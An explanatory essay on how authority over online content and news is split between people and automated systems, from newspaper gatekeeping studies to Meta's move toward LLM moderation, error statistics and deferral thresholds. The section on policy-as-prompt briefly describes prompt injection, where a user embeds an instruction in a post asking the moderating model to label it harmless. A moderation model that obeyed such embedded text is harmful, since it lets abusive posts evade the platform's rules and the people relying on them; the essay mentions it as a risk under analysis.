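# Shared human and machine control over online content, recommendations and news, and who answers for it

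## What it means for a machine to share a decision about content

Any large website that carries other people's words and pictures has to settle a few questions about each item: whether it may stay up, how many people will see it, and in what order. News organisations face similar questions about stories, headlines and front pages. Editors used to settle nearly all of them. On social media, software now settles many, and people settle the rest, often with a suggestion from the software in front of them. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024), classifiers go through what users post and determine what stays up, what comes down and what goes to a human reviewer, while other AI systems rank posts for each user. (The Oversight Board is the body that Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up to review its moderation decisions. A classifier is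 a model that gives an item a score for how likely it is to belong to a category, such as hate speech.)

Decision authority here means the recognised power to settle such a question. Most of the ideas for working out who has it predate the software and come from research on newspapers and firms.

### From one gate to a chain

Gatekeeping means deciding which information reaches an audience and how prominently it appears. The metaphor comes from the social scientist Kurt Lewin, who wrote that an item travelling through a channel has to pass certain points that work as gates. In his account, a gate is governed either by impartial rules or by a person or group with the power to choose between "in" and "out".

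The journalism researcher David Manning White applied the idea to newspapers in *The "Gatekeeper"* (White, 1950). He studied the wire editor of a morning paper in the American Midwest, who chose the national and international news for some 30,000 households. White called him Mr. Gates. For a week in February 1949, Mr. Gates kept all the news agency copy he rejected. At one each morning, after finishing his pages, he went through the pile and wrote on each piece why he had rejected it, if he could remember.

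The paper printed 1,297 of the roughly 12,400 column inches that came in that week, about a tenth. Some of Mr. Gates's notes show plain prejudice ("He's too Red"). When an American cardinal criticised the news agencies' coverage of a trial, Mr. Gates rejected all three agencies' versions of the story in one evening, twice calling it propaganda. He told White that he disliked Truman's economics, daylight saving time and warm beer, but ran stories on them if he had nothing more important to print.

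White concluded that the selection of news was "highly subjective", but his own tally only partly supports this. In 423 of the 1,333 rejections, Mr. Gates judged the event not worth reporting. The other 910 involved a choice among reports, including 640 (nearly half of all rejections) that he turned down because the page was full or the hour was late. Taste and space are hard to separate, since the page fills with stories the editor liked earlier in the evening. Still, much of the selection depended on the size of the page and the order in which copy arrived, neither of which Mr. Gates chose. The study also covered only one editor for one week, and he explained his decisions from memory.

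Mr. Gates was one of several gatekeepers. White described a "chain of communications" that ran from the reporter through a rewrite man, a bureau chief and the agencies' state editors to the wire editor, and anyone along it could stop a story. Mr. Gates could choose only from the stories that reached him. In 1956, Walter Gieber studied 16 Wisconsin wire editors and found that they were "passive" and did not examine what came over the wire in a truly critical way. *The Roots of a Sociology of News* (Reese and Ballinger, 2001) discusses White's article alongside Warren Breed's 1955 study of social control in the newsroom, which looked beyond one editor's personal reasons. Lewin had already advised researchers to start by identifying the actual gatekeepers, which is harder to do now.

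The chain for online content has roughly six links. People set rules. Software or a complaining user detects an item that may break them. A person or a system decides whether it stays. A ranking system determines how many people see it. A news organisation may publish it under its own name. Afterwards there may be a review. Both of Lewin's kinds of gate occur in this chain. A classifier with a threshold (the score above which the system acts without asking a person) is a clear example of a gate run by rule, but the rule may not be impartial, since people chose the threshold and the examples from which the classifier learned. *Reconceptualizing Gatekeeping in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Voinea, 2025) argues that with AI systems in general, gatekeeping power moves to whoever designs and configures them.

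Voinea also thinks that the chain is the wrong picture. He argues that journalists, algorithms, audiences and engineers act in parallel, and that what a system shows today changes what people click on, which changes what it shows tomorrow. His description seems right, although his article is a synthesis of about 80 existing works and he calls parts of the framework provisional. A chain is still useful for the narrower job of finding out who decided what about a given post, as long as one remembers that the outcome feeds back into later decisions.

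Researchers disagree about whether platforms have gates at all. Van Dalen, in *Algorithmic Gatekeeping for Professional Communicators*, treats social media algorithms as gatekeepers with real power over what news people see. Schroeder (2024), in *Content moderation and the digital transformations of gatekeeping*, argues that platforms lack the gatekeeping of content, and that this is part of why moderation is so difficult. Much of the dispute is over whether a gate is only a check before publication or also includes decisions about prominence, as in the definition above. Most posts are published without a human check, but every ranked feed is a gate under the broader meaning.

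### What authority consists of

Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026), in *FAccT-Checked*, a review of some 200 works on AI and journalism, divide editorial authority into three parts:

- **Decision rights**: the power, which an institution confers, to select, order and frame information and to make it visible.
- **Epistemic warrant**: whose judgment counts as knowledge. Journalists get it from professional credentials, from norms of verification and from the conventions of news writing.
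- **Responsibility**: who must answer for the outcome. For this to mean much, others have to be able to trace how a decision came about, and the people it affects have to be able to contest it.

Mr. Gates had more or less all of them. His newspaper gave him the right to choose, he had twenty-five years of experience in the trade to guide his judgment, and readers with a complaint knew which newspaper to write to.

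Sorrentino and colleagues call the parts of authority interdependent and define authority as all of them together, but much of their account describes the parts separating. Their main example is a journalist who works with a large language model (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text that can follow written instructions. She stays accountable for what she publishes, while her control over how the text is produced shrinks. They describe authority as moving inward to the software and outward to the companies that supply it.

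"Migration" is slightly misleading on the authors' own definition. If authority takes all three parts together, then once they have separated nobody has authority over the story in the full sense. What has moved to the model is some of the deciding and some of the credibility. The responsibility has stayed with the journalist. (Some philosophers would assign it to the whole system of people and machines, which is a separate argument.)

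On platforms too, a person can have one of these parts without the others, even when no machine is involved. A contract reviewer may have the right to remove a post in a language she reads badly, so she has little warrant for the decision. A historian who points out under a photograph that it comes from a different war has the warrant but no decision right. A chief executive may have to answer to a parliament for a removal he never heard of. The paper says that another team could have organised the same literature differently, so its scheme is best used as a list of things to look for rather than treated as a discovery.

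### Formal and effective authority

Having the right to decide is different from controlling what happens, a distinction economists have worked out in more detail than media scholars. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and the actual control real authority. They claim that real authority tends to go to whoever has the information.

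The model has a superior and a subordinate who must choose among projects that look alike until someone studies them. The superior studies them successfully with probability $E$, the subordinate with probability $e$. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best, which is worth $B$ to her. If she isn't and he is, he proposes the project that *he* likes best. She could refuse. But some of the projects are bad enough that a blind choice is worse than doing nothing, and his proposal is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average, where $\alpha$ (above 0 and at most 1) measures how well his preferences agree with hers. So she rubber-stamps it. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is

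$$u_P = E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

where $g_P(E)$ is what it costs her to get informed.

The subordinate therefore gets his way with probability $(1-E)\,e$, although he has no right to decide anything. If, for example, she is informed 10% of the time and he is informed 90% of the time, his choice prevails in 81% of cases and hers in 10%. In the remaining 9% there is no project.

Aghion and Tirole list several circumstances that shift control downwards, and two of them are everyday conditions in content moderation: urgency and overload. For a superior with $m$ identical subordinates, the best level of attention satisfies

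$$(1-\alpha e)\,B = g_P'(mE)$$

The left side is the gain from giving any one subordinate a little more attention, and the right side is the burden of adding that attention to the total she already gives. Because that total is limited, doubling the number of subordinates at least halves the chance that she knows what she is approving in any given case, even though she keeps all her formal rights.

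The model also covers approval after the fact. Suppose the subordinate can act without asking, and the superior can stop him later but loses something by doing so. She will then step in only when the damage exceeds that loss, so smaller mistakes will stand. Reviewing posts after software has acted on them has the same structure.

Only part of this carries over to machines. The paper is about people in firms, and the half on initiative (subordinates work harder when they expect to get their way) doesn't apply to a classifier, which has no career incentives. The reasoning about rubber-stamping still holds, because a reviewer with a few seconds per post and a score on the screen is a badly informed superior, even if the classifier's "information" is only a statistical guess. The agreement parameter $\alpha$ can be read as how closely what the classifier learned to detect matches what the rule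 covers.

In one respect, the problem is probably worse in practice than in the model, where the superior defers only when deferring is sensible. People also show automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Sorrentino and colleagues count this bias among the ways control passes to LLMs in newsrooms.

A machine is unlikely to hold formal authority, even when a company configures a classifier to remove posts without being asked. On the account in Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's *Informal Authority In Organizations* (1999), even human subordinates lack formal authority, because the boss can always overturn their decisions. Aghion and Tirole do allow a firm to give it away, by granting an employee an irrevocable right to decide, but a company is unlikely to grant that right to a classifier, which it can reconfigure or switch off whenever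 it likes. So in practice the question about a machine is nearly always how much effective authority it has.

### Support, replacement and joint composition

How people and machines divide the work also differs in kind. In a theoretical essay on what they call machine speech (text that a computer system generates and that carries weight in decisions), Muniz and colleagues distinguish complementarity, substitution and co-construction. Roughly, the machine supports a person, replaces a person, or composes something with a person. They argue that each arrangement implies a different regime of accountability.

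They offer this as a tool for analysis and say explicitly that it is not a taxonomy of AI systems. This matters because one system can take part in more than one arrangement. A classifier replaces a reviewer when it removes a post that scores above its threshold, but supports one when it sends a less certain case to a person along with its score. Applying the scheme to classifiers stretches it a little, since a score is not really speech, but the distinction between replacing and supporting a reviewer seems to hold up.

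Accountability is easiest to work out when the machine only supports a person's decision, because we can still ask that person for her reasons. When the machine replaces the person, we have to question whoever chose to use the system and set its threshold. Joint composition is harder, since the finished text may not show which parts came from the person and which from the machine. *Technology-Mediated Communication As Co-Production Between Humans and Machines* (2020) addresses the worry that it is becoming harder to tell who or what is responsible for such communication, and argues that we need not avoid calling it co-produced.

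### What "co-governance" means

The term "co-governance" covers arrangements in which people and automated systems each make part of a decision. It describes how the work is divided and does not imply that the machine bears responsibility.

Chinese communication researchers often discuss the same subject, usually in terms of gatekeeping. Liu and Li (2024), in *The Barrier to Communication*, describe gatekeeping on social media as a troubled interaction among users, editors and machines. Chinese characters carry several meanings and users are inventive, but the machine follows a single logic. Liu and Li report that content is misjudged, miswritten characters are spreading and editors' professional value is declining. They propose *xietong gongzhi*, collaborative governance by several parties, which is about as close as this literature comes to the English term.

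*Transfer and Return of Media Gatekeeping Power* (Xue, Zhang and Shao, 2023) describes gatekeeping power shifting away under recommendation algorithms and then returning. Its evidence is a questionnaire, which can show what users think of media companies but not where the power actually went. Whether users felt that someone was accountable for the algorithm markedly affected whether they thought the company was meeting its social responsibilities, while transparency had a negligible effect.

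Writers also differ on whom this governance should serve. Zhang and Xu, in *The Logic of AI's Influence on Political Security and Its Risk Governance*, are concerned about the security of the state and call for stronger human checks on recommendation and a dual "human-machine" gatekeeping system, while Liu and Li worry about users' freedom to express themselves.

The United Nations University's *How Chinese Communication Scholars Understand Human-machine Relationship* reports that Chinese scholars see AI in journalism as a human-guided tool. Li and Jiang (2025), in *From ANT to the Unity of Tool and Principle*, are an exception to this view, or at least complicate it. They defend the idea of equality between people and machines in publishing, and find that the two compete in production, complement each other in review and are intertwined in distribution.

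### One photograph, step by step

The following case, including its platform, rule, newspaper and numbers, is invented to show how these ideas work together. A photographer posts a picture of bodies in a market after shelling.

| Step | What happens | Who has the formal right | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Graphic images of the dead must come down, unless they document an event of public concern; those stay up behind a warning screen. The classifier removes at a score of 0.95 and sends posts from 0.60 to a reviewer. | The company's managers | The policy staff who wrote the rule and the engineers who picked the two numbers |
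| Detecting | The photograph scores 0.83 and joins the review queue. | The company | The classifier |
| Deciding | The reviewer sees the picture, the score and the suggestion "remove". She recognises the market from the morning's news and keeps the picture up behind a warning. | The reviewer | The reviewer |
| Ranking | The system predicts that few people will click past the warning. It shows the post to 300 of the photographer's 40,000 followers. | The company | The ranking system, pursuing a goal that managers chose months earlier |
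| Publishing | A newspaper's picture editor puts the photograph on the front page. An LLM drafts the caption; she corrects the date and approves it. | The editor | The editor for the picture, the editor and the LLM together for the caption |
| Reviewing | A user complains to the platform. A second reviewer looks for a few seconds and leaves the post up. | The second reviewer | Probably the first reviewer, whose decision is on the screen |

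If the reviewer had not seen the news that morning, she would most likely have clicked "remove", even with the same screen and the same right to keep the picture. The classifier would then have had effective authority over the decision, though her job description would have been the same. If the picture had scored 0.97, no reviewer would have seen it, and at 0.55 it would have stayed up without a warning because nobody would have looked at it.

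This classifier probably also does worst on war photographs. It learned to detect gore, but the rule depends on whether the gore documents something, which is mostly not visible in the pixels. The score and the rule will usually agree on stills from horror films, so a reviewer who accepts the score without checking does little harm there. For pictures like this one, $\alpha$ is low, and she needs information that the score doesn't contain.

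The reviewer considered the photograph carefully and kept it available to 40,000 followers, but the ranking system showed it to only 300 because of a prediction about clicks. No person decided how widely to show this photograph. The company must answer for the ranking system in general, but a photographer who asks who decided to hide her picture will not get a name. The newspaper's readers, by contrast, know to ask the editor about the caption, because she answers for all of it, including phrases she let stand but would not have written herself.

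## How content moderation moved from human reviewers to automated systems

The reviewer who recognised the market in the invented example works in a shrinking occupation. For years Meta relied on tens of thousands of contract workers employed by outside firms in countries including the United States, India, Spain and the Philippines, according to The Tech Portal. Former moderators in Kenya took legal action and described post-traumatic stress after viewing extremely violent images for $1.50 an hour, according to Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*, which cites reporting by the Guardian.

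Meta first used AI for content moderation in 2017, to filter violent extremist material. Many platforms then rushed to adopt automated moderation at the start of the pandemic in 2020 (York and McSherry, 2026, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*). Classifiers are now the first line of moderation on almost all major social media platforms, according to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026). People mostly handle edge cases and appeals, and they increasingly label the examples used to train the software.

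### What happens to a post

Platforms usually check a new post with a matching system first. When someone uploads a picture or video, software computes a fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of material the company has already decided to block, such as known images of child abuse. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it catches only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes only a little when the picture changes a little, so it can also catch altered copies. With a 256-bit hash, for example, the company might count two pictures as the same when no more than 30 bits differ. A looser limit catches more cropped or recoloured copies, but also more innocent pictures that happen to look alike.

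A person judges what a picture means when adding the original to the bank, and the matching software applies that judgment to every copy without assessing what the copy means. If an employee mistakenly adds a news photograph to the bank as terrorist propaganda, every newspaper that posts the photograph will have it removed.

New material has no fingerprint in the bank, so classifiers score it. To build a classifier, people label many old posts as breaking or not breaking a particular rule, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its scores separate the two groups as well as they can. The finished classifier scores a post by how much it resembles earlier violations and does not contain the text of the rule.

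When a post scores above the threshold, the system may delete it, cover it with a warning, show it to fewer people or record a strike against the account. Less certain cases go into a queue for human reviewers, along with posts users have reported and appeals against earlier decisions. The reviewers' decisions then become training data for the next version of the classifier.

### Counting what is automated

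Finding a post and deciding what to do about it are separate acts, and either can involve software.

| | Software decides | A person decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Software finds the post** | A classifier scores a post above its threshold and removes it | A classifier sends a doubtful post to a reviewer |
| **A user reports the post** | An LLM judges the complaint | A reviewer judges the complaint |

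The most impressive percentages that companies publish often measure detection. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), for example, states that the company removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Software probably found most of those ads, but the percentage would be the same if an employee had confirmed every removal. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on the duties of online platforms, when a platform explains a restriction to a user, it must separately disclose any use of automation in detecting the content and in deciding to restrict it. The EU's public database of these explanations has a field for each, and lets the platform describe a decision as fully, partly or not at all automated. Platforms fill in the fields themselves, and "partly" can cover anything from a reviewer who used a spelling checker to one who approved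 whatever the classifier suggested.

Even a figure that covers only decisions depends on what is counted. If a reviewer bans one video and a matching system then removes 50,000 copies, software has carried out more than 99.99% of the removals, but a person has made the only judgment. Counting removals would therefore give the opposite impression of who is in charge from counting judgments, although both counts would be accurate.

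In some countries, Meta's software also enforces rules set by governments. In the second half of 2025, Meta restricted over 27 million items on Facebook and Instagram under local laws, though the items had not broken its own standards. That was down from over 35 million in the first half, a fall Meta attributes to a slight reduction in automated blocks in Indonesia.

The error rate that Meta publishes needs similar care. Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That is a percentage of everything posted, most of which no one would consider removing, so it doesn't show how likely it is that a given removal was a mistake. If a platform removed 0.2% of all posts and half of those removals were mistakes, it could report an error rate of 0.1%. For 200 billion items, that rate would mean 200 million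 wrongful removals, though Meta's actual number may be far lower, since it gives only an upper bound. Meta also mentions that a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a "very brief period" late in 2025.

### When the written rule becomes the instruction

LLMs change the classifier stage because they can work directly from a company's written policy. Earlier classifiers learned only from examples of how people had applied it. In the approach called policy-as-prompt, staff write the policy as an instruction in ordinary language (the prompt), give it to the model with a post, and ask whether the post breaks the policy. Neumann and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which uses a policy supplied by the developer and returns a label with an explanation.

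Moderating with a prompted language model appeals to companies because they can change the rules by editing a sentence instead of retraining the model. For example, an employee at a hypothetical platform could broaden a rule by changing "Remove posts that use a slur against a person or group" to "Remove posts that contain a slur."

| Post | "use a slur against" | "contain a slur" |
|---|---|---|
| A man calls his neighbour the slur | Removed | Removed |
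| A woman from the group uses it affectionately about herself and her friends | Stays | Removed |
| A student posts a screenshot of abuse that she received and asks for advice | Stays | Removed |
| A museum posts a newspaper headline from the 1930s | Stays | Removed |
| A man attacks the group with a code word that is not a slur | Stays | Stays |

If 10,000 posts a day contain the slur and 4,000 of them are attacks, the edit adds 6,000 removals a day, assuming the model follows both versions perfectly. The employee might have had a good reason for the edit. Under the first version, the model has to work out who a word is aimed at, and it may have been missing attacks that looked like jokes. The employee could try to keep the second-row woman's post up by adding "unless the writer belongs to the group", but posts seldom state that, so the model would have to guess from a name or wording.

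One person can make this change to a prompt in a minute, whereas changing a conventional classifier would have taken longer and involved more staff, because people would have had to relabel many old posts and retrain the model. The platform's public rules may still prohibit "hateful language". Managers keep the formal authority to set policy, but whoever writes the prompt decides much of it in practice, perhaps without thinking of the job as policy work.

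The prompt writer's control also has limits, and Neumann and colleagues focus mostly on these. An LLM usually receives instructions from several parties and is supposed to give priority to those of the company that developed it, then to those of the business using it. A platform that rents a model therefore doesn't fully control the instructions the model receives. A user can also try prompt injection, which means putting an instruction to the model in a post, such as a request to label the post as harmless. And the same policy wording may produce different decisions after the supplier updates the model.

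A careful company would test each new wording on a large set of posts before using it, which would slow the process somewhat. Neumann and colleagues think that even good testing gives no guarantee. They conclude that LLMs should only assist or supplement human decisions, because LLMs can't take responsibility for their output. Their paper relies on other people's research and contains no new experiment. The point about responsibility applies equally to the classifiers that have been removing posts unaided for years, so anyone who accepts it has to object to those too. A stronger objection, specific to prompts, is that a company can change its policy very easily by rewording one, and outsiders would find it hard to notice such an important decision.

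### Meta's transition

In January 2025 Meta announced changes to allow more speech on its platforms. In May it said it was shifting work to AI, according to WYSU (2025), an American public radio station. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) linked a continuing fall in mistakes to "more targeted deployment of automated systems".

The larger announcement came on 19 March 2026. Meta (2026) said that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors for enforcement. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) adds that LLMs underlie the new tools and that the reviewers whom Meta had been paying came from firms such as Accenture. Meta listed several results from early tests:

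- The systems found and stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details, which no review team had caught.
- User reports about accounts impersonating the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%.
- In adult sexual solicitation, the systems caught twice as many violations as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes.
- They worked in languages that 98% of people online speak, while Meta's earlier coverage was about 80 languages.

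In fraud, impersonation and solicitation, the rule is fairly clear and the offender is trying to hide. These cases are a poor guide to satire or political insult, where people may agree on everything a post contains and still disagree about whether it breaks the rule.

In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta also promised to move to "AI-first enforcement" only once the technology had consistently outperformed existing systems in all its tests. People would still write the policies, train and evaluate the models, and make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. The Community Standards, Meta's rules for users, would stay the same, and only their enforcement would change. The invented slur rule is a reason to doubt that the rules and their enforcement are so separate. Meta doesn't explain in either announcement how its models receive the policy, so it is unclear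 how much depends on the wording of a prompt.

The four co-chairs of the Oversight Board replied within days. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the chance to reduce wrongful removals, improve moderation in neglected languages and spare reviewers some of the worst material. They warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and urged Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

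Three months later, the Financial Times reported that LLMs had taken over about half of Meta's requests for human review. The company wanted to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026 and expected to save billions of dollars a year. The report relied on four unnamed people, according to iFeng's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* places the replacement of the first half in 2025, while iFeng and Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом* place it in 2026. Ekonomichna Pravda also treats the 90% figure as a possibility. If 2026 is right, Meta handed over half of this work within about six months, though it had said the change would take years.

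"Half" here means half of the cases that would otherwise have gone to a person, a much smaller group than all moderation decisions. Suppose that software settles 900 of every 1,000 cases and sends 100 to a person. If an LLM takes over 50 of those 100, the share that people decide falls from 10% to 5%, and if it takes over 90, the share falls to 1%. The change is modest in overall volume, but these 100 cases probably include most of the hard ones, because they are the cases that the older software could not settle confidently or that somebody had complained about. iFeng and Ekonomichna Pravda both report that appeals generally still went to people.

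Meta disputed that cost was the motive and cited quality instead. The Financial Times also reported that the company had been using Google's model Gemini for moderation and had told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The switch gives Meta control over both the policy and the model that interprets it. But the model used for moderation therefore changed within months of the March announcement, and results for the earlier model may not hold for the new one.

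In August, Reuters published an investigation of Project OT, a wider plan at Meta to have AI take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees. The investigation is only loosely connected to the moderation cuts, though people often mention the two together. The Standard's version of the article, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), reports that executives considered scenarios that would have shrunk some teams by as much as 60%, and that Meta declined to say which teams. Meta laid off 10% of its workforce in May and cancelled a second round planned for November. The investigation is evidence that the company was under pressure to replace people and that some of its expectations of AI had been too high, but it doesn't show how many moderators left. Politis' summary of the Reuters article, *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, reports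 that in June hackers exploited a new AI customer support tool to get into well-known Instagram accounts. This bears on enforcement because in March Meta had presented an AI support assistant as a way for users to find out why a post had come down and to follow an appeal.

On 25 November, the Guardian published accounts from Meta employees who described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their members. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) gives smaller losses, of a third to a half of the staff. One employee tried to consult particular teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. The cuts affected both contractors and the full-time staff who had dealt with complicated cases. The employees said the AI systems misjudge context, especially in languages other than English, and often remove posts that should stay.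 Users then find it harder than before to reach a person who can correct the mistake.

Even Meta employees often can't tell why a post was treated as it was, according to Arab48's (2026) account of a Guardian article, because the systems combine LLMs with older algorithms that filter and classify posts, and thousands of constantly changing factors affect the outcome. Several employees thought AI had helped the company draw attention away from controversial decisions about political content. They couldn't rule out political motives in the design of the algorithms, and said these would be difficult to verify. Meta said claims that enforcement was based on political affiliation or advocacy were baseless.

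### Does the software make fewer mistakes?

Meta has answered its critics mainly by citing its latest tests. It told the Guardian that the new systems on average "make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations. This is important if true, because moderation usually involves a trade-off between removing too much and missing too much, and Meta claims an improvement on both.

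A model that learned from human reviewers can plausibly come closer to an expert's judgment than the average reviewer does. Reviewers with only a few seconds per post make many mistakes, but different reviewers' mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of examples, so the model can learn the pattern their decisions share.

Meta hasn't disclosed enough to evaluate the claim. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that the company's statement doesn't explain how the tests worked, which languages they covered or what counted as a mistake, and that nobody has independently verified the results. Meta says it compares its systems with its most experienced reviewers before deployment. If the 13% comes from that kind of comparison, a "mistake" is a disagreement with those reviewers, and a model that made the same errors as those reviewers would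 score well.

An average can also hide a serious failure, so Meta's claim and the employees' complaint about other languages could both be true. As an invented example, suppose that four-fifths of the test posts were in English and that human reviewers were equally accurate in every language. If the model made 30% fewer mistakes than people in English and 55% more in other languages, it would make 13% fewer overall.

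Speed also matters, because a faster system can make more mistakes in total even if its error rate per decision is lower. A system that makes 87 mistakes where people made 100 will make 174 if it acts on twice as many posts. This is roughly the employees' point that faster systems spread errors more widely.

Outside research gives the complaints some support, although it doesn't test Meta's systems. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), which Neumann and colleagues cite, Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial moderation services and found that they missed hate speech in coded language and wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and posts that argued against hatred. Moving a service's threshold can't fix both kinds of error, since a lower one would flag more reclaimed slurs and a higher one would miss more coded abuse. Neumann and colleagues also list biases and weaker performance in non-English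 text among the reasons LLMs were not yet widely used to moderate content independently, although Meta, at least, has started using them this way if the Financial Times is right.

The evidence on how automated systems handle satire is mostly assertion. Meta says its LLMs catch nuance better than older classifiers, but the Oversight Board's co-chairs say AI systems still struggle with it. An insider quoted in the Financial Times report said the models still removed harmless content or shadow-banned it (quietly reduced its audience). None of them gives an error rate. A useful test would measure wrongful removals separately for satire, reclaimed slurs and quoted abuse in each language, and let people from the affected communities decide which removals were wrongful.

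### Counting wrongful takedowns from outside

Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, has tried to measure the problem by collecting cases. It counted 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and, according to Infobae, 514 incidents there in the first six months of 2026, almost a fivefold increase in the monthly rate. Several reports, including *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), give the same figure for 2025 but put Meta's 2026 figure at 657, which according to Infobae is the total for all platforms, in 44 countries.

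It is hard to say how much of the increase reflects more takedowns, because the group can count only the incidents it documents, and it will hear of more as it becomes better known or as elections draw attention to the subject. The incidents on its list are not necessarily errors, and AI did not necessarily cause them. For example, accounts supporting President Lula disappeared from Instagram shortly before the second round of Brazil's election, and Meta said that most removals followed court orders or electoral rules. If so, judges and electoral authorities decided on those removals, even if software carried them out.

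The counts show that more people reported restrictions in several politically sensitive places while Meta was replacing reviewers. Outside groups can't use them to work out what share of Meta's decisions were wrong, because only Meta knows how many decisions it made. If Meta published the error rate among removals by language and type of rule, that would settle more of this argument than collecting more cases.

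### Learning from yesterday's reviewers

The Financial Times reported that Meta's models learn from past decisions by human reviewers. Random mistakes in those decisions do limited damage, but a model picks up mistakes that many reviewers share, and it can make them more often. Suppose reviewers wrongly removed 60% of posts that used a slur affectionately, while reviewers who knew better or were less strict left the other 40% up. A model that learns to give the most likely decision would remove nearly all such posts, because removal is the most likely decision for each one. Its decisions would be more consistent than the reviewers' but wrong more often.

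A model trained on old decisions can also learn outdated rules. Many of the decisions by Meta's reviewers presumably date from before the company loosened its policies in January 2025, so a model that learned from them without correction would keep enforcing the earlier standard. Slang causes the same problem more gradually, when a word that was an insult in the training examples becomes a joke, or the reverse. A written prompt can correct some of this, but it may conflict with the training, and it takes testing to find out which one the model follows.

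Language coverage is a harder problem. Meta used to cover about 80 languages, and says the new systems work in the languages of 98% of people online. The systems presumably have few past decisions to learn from in the added languages. An LLM can apply much of what it learns in one language to another, but this works badly for insults and irony. Meta would also need experienced reviewers in the added languages to check the results against, and it is least likely to have those reviewers.

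Human reviewers will also make fewer decisions as models take over more of the queue. If people handle only appeals and occasional audits, the next model will be trained on either an unusual selection of cases or the previous model's decisions. Meta could counter this by having experts label a random sample of posts every month. That would take much less work than reviewing everything, though the sample would have to be large enough to cover small languages.

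The way human reviewers label posts already affects Meta's own statistics on violating content. In late 2025, the estimated share of Instagram views involving adult nudity or sexual activity appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed this to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which altered how they labelled the sample. The company says AI will help produce these estimates in its next reports. If the model that measures violations has learned from the same decisions as the model that removes them, both could miss the same types of violation, and those violations would also be missing from the statistics.

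## How cases are divided between machine and reviewer, and what human review adds

A platform that cuts its review staff, as Meta has done, has to be more selective about which posts it sends to human reviewers. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the usual practice of setting two fixed thresholds and sending the posts that score between them to a reviewer. Engineers call this handover deferral.

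### Putting a price on each mistake

Let $p$ be the probability that a post breaks the rules, $M$ the cost of a miss (a violating post that stays up) and $W$ the cost of a wrongful removal. Leaving the post up costs $pM$ on average, and removing it costs $(1-p)W$. With no reviewer available, removal has the lower expected cost when

$$pM > (1-p)\,W, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{W}{M+W}.$$

A platform that considers wrongly removing a post as bad as missing a violation should remove a post when the estimated probability that it breaks the rules reaches 0.5. If the platform considers a wrongful removal nine times as bad as a miss, it should wait until the probability reaches 0.9.

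Review has a cost $R$, which includes the reviewer's wage and any harm the post does while it waits. The reviewer may also be wrong, at an expected cost $H$. Deferral pays when the cheaper of the two automatic options still costs more than that:

$$\min\{\,pM,\ (1-p)\,W\,\} > R + H.$$

The platform in the invented photograph case sent posts scoring between 0.60 and 0.95 to a reviewer. If $R+H$ is 3 for every post, those thresholds make sense when a miss counts as a loss of 5 and a wrongful removal as a loss of 60, so whoever chose them treated a wrongful removal as twelve times as bad as a miss, perhaps without discussing it. The photograph scored 0.83. The average loss would be 4.15 from leaving it up, 10.2 from removing it and 3 from reviewing it, so it goes to a reviewer. If a backlog raises $R+H$ to 4.5, the same rule and classifier send only posts scoring between 0.90 and 0.925 to a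 reviewer, and the photograph stays up without a warning screen.

All of this assumes that the score is a real probability, meaning that about 83 of every 100 posts with a score of 0.83 break the rule. Scores can become less accurate if the classifier isn't updated as posts change. The harm from mistakes also varies, since missing a death threat is worse than missing an advert for fake sunglasses, so a platform needs different thresholds for different rules.

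Lykouris and Weng add that the average harm of a group of posts can be a poor guide to how much a reviewer would contribute. For example, one group might contain only slightly distasteful posts, while another mixes harmless jokes with serious threats. The average harm might be the same in both, but a reviewer can do much more good in the mixed group.

### When the person will do better

The reviewer's expected loss from errors, $H$, usually varies from post to post. A reviewer who reads a language badly may do worse than the classifier, even on a post where the classifier's confidence is low. Older methods, called rejection learning, send a case to a reviewer whenever the classifier's confidence is low, regardless of who the reviewer is. "Learning to defer" trains the classifier to predict when the reviewer will do better.

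In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag train two functions together. A classifier predicts the label, and a "rejector" determines whether the classifier or the expert should settle the case. The training loss counts the classifier's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the expert's mistakes on the cases handed over. Training therefore requires examples of the expert's decisions as well as the right answers.

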